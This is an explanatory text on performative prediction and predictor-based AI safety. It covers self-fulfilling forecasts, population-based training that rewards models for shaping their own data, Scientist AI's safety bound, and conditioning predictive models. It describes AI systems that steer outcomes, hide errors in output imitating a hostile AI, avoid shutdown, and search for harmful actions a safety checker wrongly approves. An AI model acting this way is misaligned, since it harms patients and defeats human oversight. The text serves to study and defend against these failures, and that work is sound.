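Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they would improve monitoring first. The hospital robot's preparations are simple enough that a lift controller and a temporary door pass can handle them. MONA would be more useful for an agent whose plans are too complicated for people to check, provided people can still judge its individual steps.

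## When a prediction changes what it predicts

When a hospital shares its robot's forecasts, people may change their plans in response. Suppose the robot forecasts how crowded the main corridor will be at visiting time, and a screen by the entrance shows the figure. Visitors who see a high figure take the stairs or come back later, so the corridor ends up emptier than forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank that expects a customer to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

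Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. With performative predictions, each model produces its own data, so the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on outcomes from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, and D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people have responded to that model. This is hard to minimise because changing θ changes both the forecasts and the outcomes, and engineers usually don't know D in advance.

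### Retraining until the forecast fits

Suppose congestion is the share of the corridor's capacity in use, and publishing a forecast f leads to actual congestion of 0.8 − 0.5f. Congestion was 0.8 before the hospital installed the screen, so the first forecast is 0.8. Visitors respond, and congestion falls to 0.4. Engineers see the error and retrain the model, which now forecasts 0.4. This attracts more visitors, and congestion rises to 0.6. Further retraining brings congestion to 0.5, then 0.55, and the forecast settles near 0.53, where f equals 0.8 − 0.5f.

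Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that result from using it, so that retraining would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the outcomes. In the corridor, changing the forecast moves congestion half as far in the opposite direction, so each retraining halves the remaining error.

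If visitors reacted twice as strongly, congestion would be 0.8 − f, and the forecast would alternate between 0.8 and 0 forever. A forecast of 0.4 would come true, but retraining would never reach it. One remedy is to move the forecast only halfway towards the latest data, which here gives 0.4 in one step. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a method that similarly slows retraining to prevent large jumps.

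### Two forecasts that both come true

Publishing some forecasts makes them more accurate. Suppose a hospital publishes the chance that a ward will run out of blankets. If the forecast is below 50%, nurses take only what they need, and the ward runs out on 10% of days. At 50% or more, they stock up early, and the ward runs out on 95% of days.

| Published forecast | What nurses do | Days with a shortage | Average squared error |
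|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Take what they need | 10% | 0.090 |
| 95% | Stock up | 95% | 0.048 |

Both forecasts are self-consistent, meaning each is correct once people have responded to it. Retraining would keep whichever one the hospital started with, and both would pass a calibration test. But the choice between them determines whether the ward runs short on one day in ten or almost every day. The Brier score, the squared error used earlier to test forecasts, is lower for the forecast that causes the shortages, because a near-certain event is easier to predict.

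Better accuracy tests wouldn't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape their own data and still produce forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such forecasts are valuable.

The forecast with the lowest error may be wrong. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose that chance is 0.6 + 0.3 × (f − 0.5), where f is the forecast probability of heads. A forecast of 64.3% matches the resulting chance of heads and has an average squared error of 0.230. A forecast of 75% is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, but its error is 0.225. The exaggeration adds a little error by being inaccurate but removes more by making the coin less random.

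Aiming for a stable model can be just as unhelpful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a self-fulfilling case in which methods that look for stable models end up with the highest performative risk. If a forecast f makes the chance of heads 0.5 + 0.8 × (f − 0.5), for example, retraining always moves the forecast towards 50%, where the error is 0.25, while forecasting heads with certainty has an error of only 0.10. Neither goal accounts for whether heads is a good outcome, so the hospital has to state separately that it wants few shortages.

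### Training that rewards influence

A predictor that could affect its own data won't necessarily learn to do so. Ordinary training scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't reward a prediction for making later ones easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests to find out when predictors learn to affect their data anyway, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

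In one test, a model has to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended prediction is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for each gives an average total squared error of 2 per step, while always predicting 0 for the first and just over 0.5 for the second gives about 1.25. A model trained in the ordinary way didn't learn to do this.

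The researchers then added population-based training, which trains several copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make their own future easier to predict. The measure of error had not changed, but the selection favoured copies that had done this.

In another test, an agent repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point and increased its reward at the next step by one point. The agent was supposed to consider only the immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again often produced agents that did.

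Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, went wrong even without selection among copies. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so it credits the second cooperation with the reward from the first. The hospital robot made a similar mistake when it learned from the operators' records that entering a ward made a clear path more likely.

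Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that repeatedly moves the models between copies of the environment, so a model that makes the future easier helps whichever model comes next. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in most versions of both tests.

It didn't work well in their third experiment, a simulated news service that predicts which articles users will click. Showing users an article increased their interest in the topic, and users who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate, so a less accurate model could pass a test that a more accurate one would fail.

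These experiments used tiny models, and the news simulation was built on the assumption that articles change people's interests. They show that the problem can happen, but not how common it is in commercial systems. MONA, a later method of short-sighted training, prevented several multi-step tricks in its own tests. However, a developer who trained ten agents with MONA and kept the one with the best results after a month would again be selecting for long-term effects. The hospital would do the same if it tried several congestion predictors on the screen and kept the most accurate one.

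### Acting to reduce surprise

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents routinely act to make the world fit their predictions. In Filan's interview *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains that an agent can reduce prediction error by changing either its prediction or the world. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but isn't, can revise the expectation or pick up the cup. Similarly, a robot that expects a full battery and finds it at 40% can change its estimate or go and charge.

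To choose between plans, an active inference agent calculates the expected free energy of each one and picks the lowest. A common form is

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p(o) ) + E[ H( p(o | s) ) ]

Here π is a plan, o an observation and s a state of the world. The forecast q(o | π) gives the probability of each observation if the agent follows the plan, while p(o) describes the observations the agent is built to expect. The first part, the risk, is the KL divergence between these two distributions, a measure that also appears in the Dreamer training loss. The other part, the ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe even if it knew the state. It is high for plans that rely on unclear sensor readings.

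A well-known objection is that an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would go into a dark room and stay there. Suppose the robot can either work as usual, making a punctual delivery 80% of the time and a late one 20% of the time, or park in a dark cupboard, where it always sees darkness. Its built-in expectations are 90% punctual deliveries, 9% late ones and 1% darkness. Assume the ambiguity of working is 0.30.

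| Plan | Average surprise | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work as usual | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Park in the cupboard | 0.00 | 4.61 | 0.00 | 4.61 |

An agent that minimises average surprise chooses the cupboard, but one that minimises expected free energy goes to work, because it is built to expect deliveries, not darkness. Kulveit accepts that without something like these built-in expectations, an active inference system would mostly try to make its environment more predictable. The usual solution is fixed priors, which are expectations that experience can't change. An animal built to expect a certain body temperature can't get used to being cold, so it has to find warmth.

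This answers the objection, but only by putting the agent's aims into p(o), so active inference doesn't offer a way to build an agent without aims. Engineers have to choose the expectations in p(o) just as they would choose a reward, and they can make the same mistakes. For example, a robot built to expect punctual deliveries might hold the lift for itself.

Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists broadly accept that the brain predicts its sensory inputs, but that it is more controversial to claim the same equations govern action. He considers the mathematics of active inference unfinished. He also says current language models differ from active inference agents because a model's output can change the world, for instance when people post it online, but the effects return to the model's training slowly, if at all. He studies what would happen if this feedback loop became tighter.

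### Learning only from what has already happened

Training a predictor only on past events is one way to prevent its predictions from affecting the outcomes it learns from. When a language model learns to predict the next word of an old book, its guess can't change that word. This kind of training therefore gives no direct reward for self-fulfilling forecasts.

The training method matters too. Suppose a model's calculations could somehow corrupt the computer's record of the model's error. Backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, calculates how each setting affects the error according to the intended program, so it would strengthen the corruption only by accident. Trial and error would keep any change that lowered the recorded error, even if the change did so by corrupting the record.

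The protection weakens if people act on the forecasts while the model is still learning. Suppose a manager privately reads the forecasts for blankets and orders extra whenever the model predicts a shortage. The shortages never happen, so the model learns to stop predicting them, and then the manager stops ordering extra. The remedy is to record each order and give it to the model as an input, so that the model can learn that shortages happen unless someone orders more.

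Even if training doesn't reward a model for changing what it predicts, it might still produce a model with aims of its own if that were a simple way to make good predictions. Some researchers consider this unlikely, because predicting finished events doesn't require planning in the real world, so a model that can't plan should be simpler. Others think the ability to plan may come with the ability to model the world and search through possibilities. Krueger and colleagues' tests are too small to settle this disagreement about what large networks learn internally.

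*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay on AI that people can correct or shut down, argues that an ideal predictor has no goals beyond its next prediction and therefore no reason to resist a shutdown. This assumes that the predictor never gets to choose between equally valid self-fulfilling forecasts. The blanket forecasts involve such a choice, so the argument needs something more to cover them. The essay's author had planned experiments but not finished them.

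### The case for a disinterested predictor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to deal with that case directly. Their proposed system, called Scientist AI, estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The design has three main parts:

- The data distinguish facts from claims. If a nurse writes that the lift is broken, the record shows only that she wrote it, and the predictor estimates separately whether the lift is broken. This is meant to make it explain what people want and say, instead of imitating them.
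- Training never rewards a predictor for what its forecasts bring about. The rule also covers the choice of which trained version to keep, so it excludes the kind of selection that caused trouble in Krueger and colleagues' tests.
- Separate software, which people can inspect, decides which forecasts to release. It withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much.

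To handle performative predictions, the software looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q( y | x, do(publish q) )

Q is the predictor's probability for outcome y in situation x, and "do" marks an intervention, as it did for the robot's own actions. In the blankets example, the software would find both 10% and 95%, and a written rule could make it publish whichever leads to less harm. Somebody still has to choose, but people can read and criticise the rule.

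Sometimes no forecast satisfies the equation. Suppose another ward restocks whenever the forecast is 50% or higher, which cuts the chance of a shortage to 5%. Below 50% nobody restocks, and the chance is 90%. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the software can then choose the forecast closest to being consistent. But 49% misses by 41 points and 50% misses by 45, so the software would publish 49% and the ward would run short on nine days out of ten. If the software instead chose the forecast that led to the least harm, it would publish 50%, which is badly wrong but would prevent most shortages. It would be better here to withhold the forecast and ask the staff to restock.

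The paper also uses a counter to explain what it means for a predictor to be indifferent to outcomes. The counter starts at 0 and goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could publish 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5. These forecasts would all be correct, and they would steer the counter towards 5.

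Bengio and colleagues rule this out by symmetry. If up and down are interchangeable in everything the predictor learned, swapping them must leave its forecasts unchanged, so any pull towards +5 needs an equal pull towards −5. They acknowledge that this doesn't prevent steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are. A hospital has few obvious ones, since a shortage of blankets isn't interchangeable with a full supply.

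### How strong is the safety bound?

Indifferent training doesn't exclude the possibility that a dangerous predictor arises by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a bound:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group of predictors with nearly the same training loss. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million, the bound is useless because it only limits the chance to at most 1.

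The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. The paper imagines a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes in a neural network often have a common cause. An encoder that discards oxygen tubes makes the same mistake in every corridor that contains one. If a single gap in the predictor's knowledge made it misjudge all 10,000 replies, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, but those mistakes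 would hurt users just as much.

Neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Other parts of the proposal need work before anyone can test them. For example, the paper specifies what separating facts from claims must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it.

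Researchers could start a smaller experiment now by giving predictors the blanket problem. They could train some only on old records, select others by how accurate their forecasts are after publication, and count how often each group chooses the forecast that causes shortages. This would test the training rule, but not whether it still holds for very capable systems.

### Predicting what another AI would write

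A predictor without aims could still produce dangerous output if it predicts something dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text that would reach its training data. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what would probably come next given that the prompt's text exists.

Suppose a hospital asks such a model to continue a document headed "Medicine schedule, 2035". The model may infer that an AI system probably wrote it, and then predict what that system would write. If the imagined system is hostile, an accurate prediction could contain a hidden error that harms patients. This could happen even if the model has no harmful goal of its own, and the hospital may not realise that the model is imitating an AI.

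Hubinger and colleagues recommend choosing conditions that make a human author more likely, such as attributing the document to a known pharmacist. But people can only specify what the model would observe, such as a name and a date, and an AI system could have written the text and added both. The cool box had the same problem, because sensor readings can differ from the facts. Imitating a human expert may also limit the model to roughly that expert's ability.

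They still think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. Their main reason is that accurate prediction is a simple objective, so it should be easier to train a model that pursues nothing else. They also assume that the model makes the best prediction it can at each step, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues' results show how selection among models could break that assumption.

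Scientist AI separates facts from claims, which might help here because the hospital could ask how likely a schedule is to harm patients instead of asking for a continuation. This would work only if the predictor understood the schedule well enough to notice the hidden error.

### An agent built around a neutral predictor

It takes little code to turn a predictor into an agent, because the planning loop the hospital robot already uses is enough. Even with a perfectly neutral predictor, that loop might produce plans in which the robot holds the lift or avoids being switched off.

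Bengio and colleagues accept this, and state that a system may be an agent even if its predictor isn't. *The Scientist AI*, an overview from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes agency as combining intelligence, goals and the means to act. The project limits the last two, but a planning loop restores them. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, therefore argues that the guarantee applies only to the predictor by itself, and that keeping the predictor separate depends on governance.

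In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that companies want agents with goals, and suggested using the predictor in the short term to check the actions of untrusted agents. This use is more realistic, and a neutral checker has an advantage over one that might share the agent's aims. But it would work like the safety filters described earlier and have the same main weakness, which is that a planner can search for actions that the filter wrongly accepts.

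Suppose the checker approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and an agent can try 5,000 versions of a harmful action. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. The safety bound concerns what training produces, so it doesn't limit what an agent can find by searching afterwards. Before relying on such a checker, engineers would need to test it against agents trying to get past it, and limit how often an agent can retry after a refusal.
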